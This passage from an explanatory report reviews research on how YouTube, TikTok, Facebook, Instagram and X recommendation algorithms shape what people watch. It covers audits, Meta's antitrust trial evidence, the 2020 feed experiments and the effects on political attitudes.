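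This is the strongest evidence on YouTube's slant, and it suggests a moderating effect. Hosseinmardi and colleagues list several limits: they covered only desktop viewing, replayed the histories in early 2023, and compressed several months of watching into two or three days. They also scored whole channels, which misses differences between videos on the same channel.

The gap is also hard to interpret for two reasons. The people whose histories the bots copied had already been getting recommendations, so what the study calls their preference includes any effect those recommendations had on it. And a moderate average can hide a supply of extreme videos. If 3 of the 30 videos in a sidebar are far right, a bot that picks at random will pick one of them a tenth of the time, but a committed viewer may pick one every time. The result is therefore strong evidence against the idea that YouTube pulls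 passive viewers towards extremes, but much weaker evidence against the idea that it helps determined viewers find extreme videos.

The design also measures slant rather than viewing time, so it provides no estimate of how many of the hours in Mohan's 70% figure would have gone to other videos, or to no videos, without the recommendations.

### Tilting the recommendations on purpose

Recommendations may change what people watch without changing their opinions. Liu and colleagues tested this by building a site that looked like YouTube and controlling its recommendations. They ran four experiments with 8,883 participants in total. Three of the experiments tested filter bubbles, using videos about gun control or the minimum wage.

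Participants in these three answered a survey and, a week later, saw an opening video, which they could watch or skip. They then chose each next video from four suggestions, in a session of 15 to 30 minutes. The suggestions were YouTube's real recommendations, rearranged by the researchers. In the slanted version, three of the four agreed with the video just watched and one disagreed. In the balanced version, two agreed and two disagreed. A second survey after the session measured opinions on the policy, hostility towards the other party and trust in mainstream news.

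The fourth experiment tested for a rabbit-hole effect by assigning people to fixed sequences of videos that either stayed at the same level of extremity or became steadily more extreme.

The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how much time they spent on the site, but had no detectable polarising effect on their opinions. The surveys were sensitive enough to detect some effects, since the opening video had some effect on people with moderate views. The researchers could make the recommendations more slanted than YouTube's own, so the result is also evidence about how a more partisan system might behave, including, perhaps, the one YouTube used before 2019.

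The experiment changed the mix of suggestions only slightly, though. Someone choosing at random would pick a video that agreed with the last one three-quarters of the time in the slanted version and half the time in the balanced one. Both groups still watched political videos, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of watching those rather than, say, cooking videos.

Half an hour of viewing can't show what years of recommendations do, as Liu and colleagues accept. They also don't rule out effects on small groups of unusually susceptible people. Someone who watches YouTube for an hour a day spends 365 hours on it in a year, 730 times the longest session in the study. Each half hour might shift opinion by an amount too small to detect. The total could be large if these shifts added up, but it would stay near zero if each faded before the next, and a short experiment can't show which happens.

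Another study by Haroon and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues summarise, provides a little evidence on longer exposure. The researchers followed more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users over time and nudged them towards balanced news. The users watched more of it, and their attitudes didn't detectably change. But years of increasingly one-sided videos might have a different effect.

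## TikTok: what the videos shown to users reveal about how they were picked

TikTok gives its users less choice than YouTube does. The app opens on the For You page, which plays one short video after another with no list to pick from. A separate Following page shows videos from accounts the user has chosen, but Pew Research Center (2024), in a study of the accounts that Americans follow, describes TikTok use as happening largely on the For You page.

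### How many views come from the For You page

The best available figure is that 73% of TikTok views come from the For You feed. It comes from Metricool, the marketing-tools company behind the Shorts percentages, not TikTok. The trade publication Net Influencer reports that Metricool analysed 2.31 million posts by its customers, from more than 92,000 accounts worldwide, in the first two months of 2025 and 2026. In early 2026, 11% of views came from creators' profiles, 10% from hashtags, 4% from search and only 2% from the Following page. The For You share was the same a year earlier.

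Like the Netflix and YouTube figures, this is an attributed share. It counts views rather than minutes. The data also comes from Metricool's customers, who take posting seriously enough to use its software. A clip that someone posts for 40 friends probably gets a larger share of its views from followers.

Software also ranks search results and hashtag pages, and including them raises the 73% to 87%. The share of videos from accounts the user doesn't follow must be lower than 73%, because the For You page includes some videos from accounts the user follows.

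### Matching videos to what a user did earlier

*TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) used users' own records to examine why TikTok's software picked the videos it showed them. European law entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds on them, and 347 TikTok users had requested theirs and donated it to an earlier research project. Vombatkere and colleagues analysed the first 1,000 videos for each of the 220 users who had watched that many. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok would watch 1,000 videos in about three days.

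TikTok's files identified each video only by a code, so the researchers had to look up its creator and hashtags. They dropped tags like #fyp, which people attach to all kinds of videos, and grouped tags on the same subject, such as #bieber and #belieber. They then counted a video as explained if it met any one of seven rules. The first rule was met if the video had the same creator as any of the previous 50. Two more were met if it shared a hashtag with one of those 50 that the user had liked or watched to the end. Another two checked for the same creator among the liked and finished videos, which the first rule already covered. The last two used the whole record of videos the user had saved as favourites and accounts the user had followed.

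Suppose a new user watches a video about sourdough to the end. If another sourdough video appears 30 videos later, it counts as explained, but one that appears 60 videos later counts only if another rule covers it.

The rules accounted for slightly more than half of the videos. Some of those matches must be luck, because popular subjects turn up in everyone's feed. To measure this, Vombatkere and colleagues shuffled the videos among the users, and the rules still accounted for 20% of them. Subtracting those 20 points from about 50 leaves 30, so they conclude that TikTok used a person's known interests to pick 30 to 50% of the first thousand videos.

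Subtracting all 20 points is a little harsh, since a lucky match matters only if the video wasn't personalised anyway. If *p* is the personalised share, the rules catch all of it, and 20% of the other videos match by luck, then

*p* + 0.20 × (1 − *p*) = 0.50, so *p* = 0.375

That is 37.5%, comfortably inside the published range.

The researchers also ran five automated accounts that had no real interests and watched, skipped, liked and followed according to fixed probabilities. The rules explained 31% of the videos these accounts were shown. TikTok may have been responding to their random likes. It may also keep showing an account whatever is popular in its country that week, and under the rules those videos would look like a response to personal taste.

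The rules explained 74% of the videos shown to the most personalised quarter of users, but only 31% of those shown to the least personalised quarter. The first group had liked 14% of their videos, compared with 3% for the second. Accounts they already followed supplied 30% of the first group's videos and 2% of the second's. Vombatkere and colleagues conclude that likes and follows do most to personalise the feed. But the method is biased towards that conclusion, because someone who likes a lot of videos gives the rules more chances to find a match.

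### The videos that earlier behaviour doesn't explain

TikTok's software chose all the videos on these people's For You pages, but the rules could detect its reasons for only a third to a half of them.

One likely reason is exploration, or showing people something new to find out whether they like it. Vombatkere and colleagues suggest that exploration may also keep users from leaving. Another motive was diversity, which TikTok gave in 2020 as its reason for planning to promote creators without many views or likes (Weiss 2020, Tubefilter). Other videos may have been shown because they were popular with everyone.

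But some of the remainder was probably personalised in ways the researchers couldn't see. The rules compare creators and hashtags, not what happens in the video, so a clip without hashtags can match only through its creator. Recommenders also learn from similar users. If people who like sourdough tend to like pottery, TikTok may have very good evidence for sending a sourdough fan a pottery video, even though nothing in that fan's record matches it. New users could also pick a few broad interests at sign-up, according to Tech Brew's *TikTok tells us more about "the algorithm"* (2020), but none of the seven rules used those.

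Vombatkere and colleagues accept that their method sometimes gives only a lower bound. As evidence that the unexplained videos weren't personalised, they report that, on average, such a video would also have been unexplained in 92% of the other users' feeds. That isn't very convincing, because a video on an obscure hobby would match almost no one's record, not even that of a user it suited.

A newer audit, *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026), avoids part of this problem by assigning interests to its accounts. The researchers ran 68 accounts from American internet addresses. A language model read each video's description and transcript and decided whether the video suited the account. If it did, the account watched the video in full, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise, the account moved on after a second or two.

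Once these feeds had settled, about 70 to 80% of the videos matched the accounts' interests, compared with 30 to 50% in the donated records. Part of the difference must come from the accounts' behaviour, since they liked and bookmarked every suitable video, which no real person does. But a model that reads transcripts also finds matches that hashtags miss, so the older study probably understated personalisation. Exploration seemed to come in bursts. For accounts interested in politics, the matching share dropped to about 20% near the end of the third and sixth days, then recovered.

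The first thousand videos an account sees may also differ from later ones. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), accounts that liked videos at random saw a wide range of subjects at first and a much narrower range after about 1,000 videos. The same study found that the results of earlier TikTok audits did not reproduce well and quickly became outdated. It also suggested that TikTok may ignore likes made through its website, which Pecher's accounts used to watch videos.

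How far TikTok follows an interest seems to depend on the subject. Pecher and colleagues trained groups of eight accounts, each group on one controversial topic, and also let them watch any cooking videos that appeared. Over 15 days, the politics group received 5,117 political videos. The flat-earth group received 735 videos on its topic, the vaccine group 126 and the climate group 6, as cooking videos gradually took over. The researchers doubt that popularity fully explains the differences, because vaccine hashtags are also very widely used. TikTok may be limiting subjects that attract misinformation. If it is, the limit also affects users who have shown no interest in misinformation, since half of the climate accounts had watched only videos that accepted climate change.

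### Political videos and test accounts

*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest election audit. Each week from the end of April to early November 2024, the researchers set up 21 new accounts on separate phones, with faked locations in New York, Texas or Georgia. On the first day, they played up to 400 videos from either Democratic or Republican channels on most accounts, and none on a neutral group. For the next six days, they went through the accounts' For You pages and played the first ten seconds of every video, according to PsyPost. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the team's description of the project, says that 323 of 567 attempts produced usable data. Those 323 accounts received about 284,000 recommendations.

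About a quarter of the recommendations had transcripts, which three language models classified by majority vote. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content favouring the other side. Both gaps appear to be in percentage points. Attacks account for most of the second gap. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of what the Democratic accounts saw in this analysis, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of what the Republican accounts saw. Both groups saw similar shares of videos praising the opposing party, at 2.9% and 2.3%.

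Real users' choices could produce these gaps even if TikTok has no rule that favours a party. The test accounts made no choices after the first day, since they watched every video for ten seconds, but TikTok's model was trained on the behaviour of millions of real people. If Democrats stop to watch attacks on Democrats more often than Republicans stop to watch attacks on Republicans, the model will predict that a new account that looks Democratic is also more likely to watch attacks on its own party.

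Ibrahim and colleagues tested a version of this explanation by building 48 models that predicted recommendations from public metrics such as likes, comments, plays and follower counts. The actual Republican lean was larger than any of the models predicted, which is good evidence that popularity alone didn't cause it. Differences in how long Democrats and Republicans watch each kind of video could still explain the lean, but only TikTok can measure those. The researchers say they can't separate the effects of users' behaviour from those of the platform's rules.

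The training videos might have contributed too. Eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, while most of the Republican ones belonged to independent creators. TikTok might reasonably treat someone who watches officeholders as interested in politics in general, and show them more of both sides.

Records from real users have the same problem. NYU's *What's in your TikTok feed?* reports that men were 12.5% more likely than women to see videos about Trump in 2024. Damon McCoy, who co-directs the project that supplied the data, said "one of those big questions" is how much of this came from the algorithms and how much from what people wanted.

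Pecher's more recent audit didn't find a Republican lean. In September 2025, four accounts trained on right-leaning videos and four trained on left-leaning ones received similar amounts of material from their own side. In January 2026, four more accounts watched and liked videos from both sides equally, and the left-leaning share of the political videos they received rose from roughly 85% to 90% over the audit. Four accounts is a very small sample, and Pecher and colleagues suspect that the news at the time contributed to the lean.

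The two audits differ too much to show that TikTok's lean has changed. Ibrahim's accounts ran on phones and watched passively in an election year, while Pecher's used the website and responded positively to every video that matched their assigned views. Still, the newer results are a reason not to assume that the 2024 gap was permanent. Neither audit tested whether the videos changed anyone's opinions.

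### Who has trained the American ranking since January 2026

On 22 January 2026, TikTok announced the transfer of its American service from its Chinese parent, ByteDance, to a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese investors. ByteDance kept nearly 20%, according to Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga*, and the software company Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX each took 15%.

The venture says in the announcement, which Silver Lake posted on its website, that it will retrain, test and update the recommendation algorithm on American users' data and keep it in Oracle's cloud. Fortune (2026) reported that the venture also reviews the app's code and sets the moderation rules for American users. Retraining could change people's feeds without anyone intending a political effect, because a model fitted to a different set of users will make somewhat different predictions.

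The venture's independence is disputed. Open Terms Archive argues that Oracle can audit the algorithm but can't change it alone or block updates from technology ByteDance still owns. In July 2026, the US Justice Department concluded that the app now "functions independently of ByteDance", so a ban on installing it on government devices no longer applied, according to MediaPost's *Federal Employees Can Download TikTok On Government Devices* (2026). That was a legal judgment rather than a test of the ranking, and some of the most important details aren't public.

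Within days of the transfer, users complained that TikTok was suppressing posts critical of President Trump and of immigration raids. In Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?*, eight researchers counted public posts from 1 to 29 January that contained political keywords such as "ice", "trump" and "epstein", and compared them with posts containing "recipe" or "oscar". The number of posts with any of these keywords fell almost to zero on 25 January, the day of a reported server outage. Posts about immigration enforcement recovered about 24 hours later, and total views also began to recover. This pattern fits a technical failure much better than political censorship.

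But the researchers couldn't see individual For You pages, so they couldn't test the complaint that these contained less politics. They also couldn't rule out small-scale suppression, and their data end a week after the transfer, perhaps before much retraining had happened. Pecher's audits took place in September 2025 and January 2026, but the accounts in the second had different instructions, so the two audits don't provide a comparison either. Metricool's figure stayed at 73% across the transfer, but it is worldwide and measures the share of views that came from the For You page, not which videos it showed. No published study seems to have compared what the same kind of American user saw on the For You page before and after the transfer.

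## Facebook and Instagram: time spent on strangers' posts, and the 2020 feed experiments

In January 2025, Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at content from friends, according to Meta, which owns both apps. The figures became public because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, sued Meta in 2020, accusing it of illegally maintaining a monopoly in "personal social networking". Judge James Boasberg ruled against the FTC on 18 November 2025, according to Lima-Strong's *Key Excerpts* (2025). His ruling, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), describes in unusual detail how people divide their time within the two apps.

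### Where the time went

Meta gave the court internal breakdowns of the time Americans spent in each part of its apps. The share spent on friends' posts had been falling for years. On Instagram it was 11% at the start of 2023, according to Feiner, who covered the trial for The Verge. On Facebook it fell by almost a quarter over the next two years, so it must have been about 22% at the start of 2023.

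Most of the lost share went to Reels, the short vertical videos that Meta added to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021 to compete with TikTok. By January 2025, Reels took up 51% of the time Americans spent on Instagram. The court found that this share had more than tripled since February 2023, which means it was below 17% then. On Facebook, the share more than doubled, and Reels became the most-used part of the app. According to trial testimony cited in the ruling, TikTok users spend more than 70% of their time in the app on the For You page. That is close to Metricool's figure of 73%, which measures views rather than time.

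Friends' original posts make up less than 15% of what people see in Facebook's main feed and 5% in Instagram's. Another of Meta's exhibits gives 25% for Facebook, but the court thought that figure might include posts that friends had reshared. The 17% figure for time spent comes from the same exhibit, so it may include reshared posts too.

Meta's public reports show a similar change over a longer period. Facebook's *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report* (2021) said that 57% of the posts people saw came from friends and family. By the first quarter of 2026, posts from friends had fallen to 19.2% of American feed views, according to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report*. Meta changed its categories between the two reports, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Unconnected posts rose from 10.7% of views at the end of 2021, a figure reported by The Cryptonomist, to 39.0% in early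 2026.

### Lower and upper bounds

The other 83% of Americans' Facebook time includes advertisements and posts from groups they have joined and pages they follow, so it overstates the time they spend on strangers' posts. In Meta's count of feed views for early 2026, which leaves out advertisements, 14.3% came from groups users had joined, 14.7% came from pages and public figures they followed, and 12.8% fell under "other".

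The 39.0% for unconnected posts is therefore a better starting point for a lower bound on Facebook. If one item in five were an advertisement (an invented figure), unconnected posts would make up about 31% of everything in the feed (0.8 × 39.0). This is a share of views, and Meta counts a video as viewed even if the person scrolls straight past it. It also leaves out viewing by people who go directly to the Reels section. A third is probably a cautious estimate of the share of time people spend on unconnected posts.

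For Instagram, the lower bound is the 51% of time spent on Reels, because the court treated every Reel as unconnected. That may be a little too broad, since the ruling describes Reels as videos by people the user doesn't know, but a user can follow a footballer she has never met, which would make his videos connected content.

The upper bound depends on whether friends' posts count as chosen by an algorithm, since Meta ranks those too. *Federal Trade Commission's Post-Trial Findings of Fact* (2025) quotes Facebook's explanation that it moves posts from friends and family "toward the top" if the user is likely to care about them. If ranking counts as choosing, algorithms choose nearly everything people see in both apps except private messages and profiles they look up on purpose.

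| What counts as chosen by an algorithm | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers' posts only, cautious estimate | about a third | 51% |
| Everything except friends' content | 83% | 93% |
| Everything the company ranks | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The first row is relevant to someone with no followers who wants to reach a large audience, because their posts can only appear in people's feeds as posts from a stranger. The last row matters more for a company that wants people to see more or less of some subject, because the company can also move friends' posts up and down.

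### Figures that helped Meta win

Meta had a strong interest in making friends' posts look unimportant. The FTC argued that Facebook and Instagram competed mainly with Snapchat, in a market for keeping up with friends and family. Meta argued that people mostly used the apps to watch strangers' videos, so the apps also competed with TikTok and YouTube, and Meta's share of that larger market was too small for a monopoly. The court accepted Meta's argument, and the 17% and 7% figures were part of the evidence for it.

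In its *Plaintiff Federal Trade Commission’s Post-Trial Memorandum* (2025), the FTC called Meta's definition of friend content "overly restrictive" but also used it to calculate that the average daily user in January 2025 saw at least 57 items from friends a day on Facebook and at least 19 on Instagram. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about how to interpret the numbers. Friends' posts can be a small fraction of a very long feed and still add up to dozens of items a day.

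The FTC also cited a 2024 Pew survey in which more than 90% of Facebook users and more than 80% of Instagram users said they used the apps to keep up with friends and family. This fits the time data if people open Instagram to check on their friends and then stay for the videos. An internal Instagram document quoted by the agency calls friend content "the hook" and says people look at it first.

The FTC's lawyers could examine Meta's exhibits and question its witnesses, which makes these figures more trustworthy than a percentage from a conference panel. They still depend on Meta's definitions, and a broader definition of a friend would raise the 17% and the 7%. The case also isn't over, because the FTC filed notice of an appeal in January 2026. MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) reports that Meta repeated the figures of 15% and 5% to the appeals court that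 August. MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that the FTC was still asking for the case to be reinstated in October.

### How much time Reels added

The trial also produced a rarer kind of evidence, an experimental estimate of how much Reels increases the time people spend on Instagram. Meta gave Reels to most Instagram users but withheld it from a control group. Those with Reels spent 48% more time on Instagram, opened the app over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, testified that he could think of nothing else that had ever "moved time by 48 percent, or anything even close to it". An equivalent experiment on Facebook had similar results.

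If people without Reels spend 100 minutes on Instagram and people with Reels spend 148, then

causal share = 48 ÷ 148 = 32%

Without Reels, people would have spent about a third less time on Instagram. If the 51% figure covered the same period as the experiment, Reels would account for 75 of the 148 minutes, of which 48 were additional and 27 would otherwise have gone to the rest of the app. In the experiment, people with Reels did spend less time in the main feed and slightly less on Stories, which disappear after a day.

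This effect is much larger than the one the Netflix researchers estimated for replacing that company's recommender with random picks, but Meta's experiment removed a whole kind of video along with the algorithm that chose it. Without those videos, people would have spent some of the extra minutes on TikTok or YouTube, where another algorithm would have picked what they watched. The 32% is a share of Instagram time, so the effect on a person's whole day must be smaller.

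The evidence is less clear on whether algorithms pushed out friends' posts. The FTC blamed Meta for neglecting those posts. The US District Court for the District of Columbia thought people were simply posting less in public and sending more private messages. An internal Instagram presentation concluded that ranking was unlikely to be the cause, because the company was running out of friends' posts to show. When Facebook showed some people 20% more friend content and others 20% less, the time they spent on Facebook hardly changed.

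### Turning down the news

Meta can also change how much of a whole category people see, as it did with news. In February 2021, it announced tests of a feed with less political content. It extended the reduction to all users in 2022, made it stricter in 2023, and ended it in January 2025.

Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, measured the effect from outside the company. They collected 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations between January 2016 and February 2025, together with the 7.9 billion reactions that users left on them. For comparison, they collected about 396,000 posts from 21 pages unrelated to news, including Walmart, Netflix and the NFL. A statistical procedure looked for abrupt changes in the number and spread of reactions and divided the nine years into 12 periods. The researchers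 then estimated how many reactions a typical outlet's typical post received in each. These are the estimates around the news reduction, leaving out a short period in 2021:

| Period | Reactions per news post |
|---|---|
| April 2020 to March 2021 | 2,397 |
| July 2021 to April 2022 | 1,793 |
| April to October 2022 | 1,185 |
| October 2022 to June 2023 | 845 |
| June 2023 to April 2024 | 520 |
| April to December 2024 | 633 |
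| December 2024 to February 2025 | 1,193 |

Talaga and colleagues report a 78% fall, from 2,397 reactions to 520. The starting figure is high because the first period includes a presidential election, and people react more to news around elections. In the two years before that period, a typical post received 1,551 reactions. Measured from that figure, the fall is still 66%.

News organisations kept posting about as much as before, so a shortage of news doesn't explain the fall. A general loss of interest in Facebook doesn't explain it either, since reactions to the non-news pages rose by 78% over the same years. But comparing news with those pages probably exaggerates the policy's effect on news. Posts compete for places in the same feed, so when Facebook moves a newspaper's post down, another post, possibly from the NFL, moves up. The policy itself may therefore have caused part of the rise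 that the researchers use as their baseline.

Reactions are also only a stand-in for views. Talaga and colleagues checked the two against each other, but a person can read a headline without clicking the thumbs-up. Meta's own reports offer some separate support, showing that posts with links fell from just under 13% of feed views in 2021 to 1.3% by early 2026. Many links don't lead to news, and publishers can post without them, but the drop makes it unlikely that news articles are as visible as they used to be.

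Reactions recovered quickly in early 2025, nearly doubling from 633 to 1,193 per post, but that was still only about half of the 2020 level. Only low-quality and medium-quality outlets gained. The statistical estimate for the start of the upturn is 9 December, with a margin of error that extends to 12 January and so includes 7 January, when Meta announced the end of its policy. Donald Trump's inauguration followed within two weeks of the announcement. The data stop in mid-February, so they can't show how much of the increase came from interest in a new president and how much came from the algorithm.

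Facebook seems to have cut one kind of content by more than half for a large part of the American public. It had announced the policy, but users scrolling through their feeds would not have known which articles were missing. The effect on what people knew about the news may have been much smaller, because visits to the outlets' own websites stayed fairly stable and Facebook said in 2021 that the most-viewed news domains accounted for only 0.31% of feed views.

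### Three experiments during the 2020 election

The largest attempt to test whether changes like these affect people's opinions took place around the 2020 presidential election, when outside academics worked with Meta's researchers to alter the feeds of consenting American users. The academics had the final say over what they published, but Meta's staff ran the experiments and handled the raw data. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as an independent observer, called the arrangement "independence by permission".

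Each of the three main experiments ran from late September to late December and compared a changed feed with the usual one.

| Change to the feed | Participants |
|---|---|
| Newest posts first | 23,391 on Facebook, 21,373 on Instagram |
| No reshared posts | 23,402 on Facebook |
| About a third less from like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook |

The first experiment replaced Meta's ranking with a chronological feed (Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues, 2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior…*). People who got the chronological feed soon spent less time on the apps. On Facebook, participants with the usual feed spent 73% more time than the average monthly user in the US, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, a drop of about 21% (1.37 divided by 1.73). On Instagram, the figures were 107% and 84%, a drop of about 11%. So in 2020, ranking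 accounted for roughly a fifth of these people's time on Facebook and a tenth on Instagram. Some of the lost time went to other apps, including TikTok and YouTube.

The chronological feed also showed participants more political content on both apps. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, but the feed also had less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

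The second experiment removed reshared posts, which many people blame for spreading outrage and false stories. In *Reshares on social media amplify political news…*, Guess and colleagues (2023) found that participants saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked and reacted less. They also knew less about current events. People had apparently been learning about current events from reshared posts, so the other results don't prove that feeds have no effect at all.

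The third experiment reduced posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. Nyhan, Settle, Thorson and colleagues (2023) report in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* that the share of such posts fell from 53.7% to 36.2%, while the share from sources with opposing politics rose from 20.7% to 27.9%. Participants partly offset the change by reacting to a larger fraction of the remaining like-minded posts.

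None of the three changes had a detectable effect on political attitudes. The surveys covered polarisation on issues and hostility towards the other party, and those in the like-minded experiment also covered the candidates and belief in false claims. Each experiment had more than 20,000 participants, so the researchers would probably have detected any sizeable average shift.

### What the null results can't rule out

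A change to the feed can have effects that offset each other. The chronological feed showed people more untrustworthy content, but also less incivility and more content from moderates. If these had opposite effects on hostility, the average would hide both. Politics was also a small fraction of what people saw on Facebook, even in autumn 2020. A large change to that part of the feed may have had little effect, particularly on people who had already heard about the election elsewhere and made up their minds. Zaller's model would predict that messages tend not to sway people with firm views.

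Three months is also short compared with the decade or more that many participants had spent on Facebook. Their friends kept the ordinary feed, and if ranking changes what politicians and newspapers post, for example, people in the experimental group see the result too. Researchers who later experimented on X suggest another reason, which is that after an algorithm is switched off, people keep following the accounts it introduced them to.

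The most public dispute was over Meta's changes to the usual feed during the experiments. Around election day, the company introduced emergency measures to limit false claims of voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) showed that the untrustworthy share of the news people saw on Facebook fell by at least 24% during this period. The control group in the chronological experiment was using this temporarily altered feed. Because the comparison covered several weeks when the measures were in place, it might mislead readers into concluding that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation.

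Guess and colleagues replied that they had compared the chronological feed with Facebook's ranking as it operated during the study, and that their paper had warned the results could differ with another algorithm or at another time. This fairly defends the experiment, but not the broader claims people made about it. About 40 of the 91 days came before election day, so the emergency measures can't have affected the whole comparison. The measures matter most for the finding on untrustworthy content. They also mean that the null result on attitudes comes from a comparison with a version of the algorithm that had unusually strong safeguards, and nobody ran the same test on the ordinary version.

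The feeds have also changed since the experiments. In 2020, Reels had only just arrived on Instagram and didn't exist on Facebook, and a year later unconnected posts made up only about a tenth of Facebook's feed views. The experiments therefore tested different ways of arranging posts that came mostly from accounts people had chosen. They are weak evidence about a feed where strangers' posts make up 39% of views, and nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment on the current feed.

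### Paying people to leave

A deactivation experiment removes the whole app, so researchers don't have to choose which algorithm to compare. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow (2020) asked 2,743 Facebook users how much money they would want in exchange for leaving the site for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. About 1,700 of them (61%) asked for less than $102, and the researchers paid a random subset of that group to leave.

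People who left Facebook for four weeks gained about an hour a day, and spent some of it watching television alone or seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news, by 0.19 standard deviations, and their views became less polarised, by 0.16 standard deviations on an index that combined several measures. That is a little under half the 0.38 rise between 1996 and 2018 in a different index of American polarisation, which the researchers cite for comparison. The reduction came from opinions on policy and from seeing less polarising news, while hostility towards the other party didn't fall significantly.

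The 2020 project repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow, Mason and colleagues (2024) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, paying some to stay away for the six weeks before the election and the rest for only one week. This time, the effects on both kinds of polarisation were close to zero, with little uncertainty, as were the effects on turnout, opinions of the candidates and belief that the election was legitimate. People who stayed away for six weeks took part in politics less, with most of the drop in online activity. Their overall knowledge score didn't change significantly, although they seemed to know less general news and may have believed fewer false stories.

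| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Apps | Facebook | Facebook and Instagram, separately |
| Participants | about 1,700 | 19,857 and 15,585 |
| Time away | 4 weeks | 6 weeks, compared with 1 |
| Knowledge | lower | no significant overall change |
| Polarisation on issues | lower | close to no change |
| Hostility to the other party | no significant change | close to no change |

The second study deserves more weight because it was more than ten times as large. The first may have overestimated the effect by chance, as small studies often do. The elections also differed. A midterm gets less attention than a presidential race, so Facebook may have supplied more of what people heard in 2018. Someone who left Facebook in the autumn of 2020 would have found the same arguments on television, in other apps and at the dinner table, so leaving might have changed little even if Facebook's messages were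 persuasive.

Neither experiment included people who would have refused the money, and the apps may influence those people most. In 2020, people who left Facebook reported slightly fewer votes for Trump, on balance, than those who stayed. The effect missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance, so it could well be chance, but a shift too small for an experiment of this size to confirm could still decide a close election.

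## X: what happened when the algorithmic feed was switched on and off

X (formerly Twitter) lets users switch between two feeds. In 2023, the "Following" feed was chronological, while the "For you" feed ranked posts and added some from accounts the user didn't follow. Because users could choose their feed, outside researchers could experiment on X's own ranking without asking the company. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with 4,965 American users, which ran for about seven weeks that summer. The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which found no effect on political attitudes, only measured what happened when people stopped using the algorithmic feed. The X experiment also measured what happened when people started using it.

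The default feed, "For you", was fully ranked, and 76% of participants were using it when the study began. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), the code X published in 2023 collected about 1,500 candidate posts each time someone opened the feed, roughly half of them from accounts the person didn't follow. If the finished feeds had the same mix, about 38% of the posts participants saw (0.76 × 0.5) would have been unconnected content, close to the 39% that Meta reports for Facebook. This estimate is rough because ranking can change the mix.

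The polling firm YouGov recruited people who used X at least several times a month. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them $2.50 to stick with it and answer a second survey. Some people therefore switched the algorithm on, some switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they already had.

### News out, activists in

Some participants (784 at the start of the study and 599 at the end) also ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in both of their feeds. A language model then labelled each post by political leaning and type of account.

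| | Following | For you |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Likes on the median post | 40 | 933 |

The biggest political change was the drop in news. Liberal and conservative outlets both lost more than half of their share. The posts that replaced them were far more popular. Average likes rose from 2,781 to 13,212, and median likes also rose, so a few very popular posts don't fully explain the increase.

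The tilt towards conservative posts was much smaller. Liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds, probably because 46% of participants were Democrats and only 21% were Republicans. The algorithm tilted each user's feed to the right of what they had chosen to follow. Among Democrats, conservative posts rose from 5.4% to 9.3% of political content. Among Republicans and independents, they rose from 52.4% to 54.2%.

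X could have produced this result without a rule favouring conservatives. Bekavac and Mayer found that the code released in 2023 multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue checkmark by 4 for people who followed them and by 2 for people who didn't. If conservatives were more likely than liberals to buy the checkmark that year, this rule would have boosted conservative posts.

Twitter's ranking also seems to have leaned right well before Elon Musk bought the company. According to Gauthier and colleagues, Huszár and colleagues found that the feed algorithm Twitter introduced in 2016 favoured right-wing content. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* cites the same work as showing that Republican members of Congress gained more from the algorithm than Democratic ones. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* raises the possibility that such gaps come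 from differences in how left-wing and right-wing accounts behave.

The pattern was different for some users on the left. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* found that the feed of 51 far-left participants gave a 21.8% boost (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 42.6) to tweets from the far-left accounts they followed. It reduced tweets from right-leaning accounts by an estimated 11.2%, but that could easily be chance. An algorithm can favour like-minded posts for each person and still add some conservative content on average.

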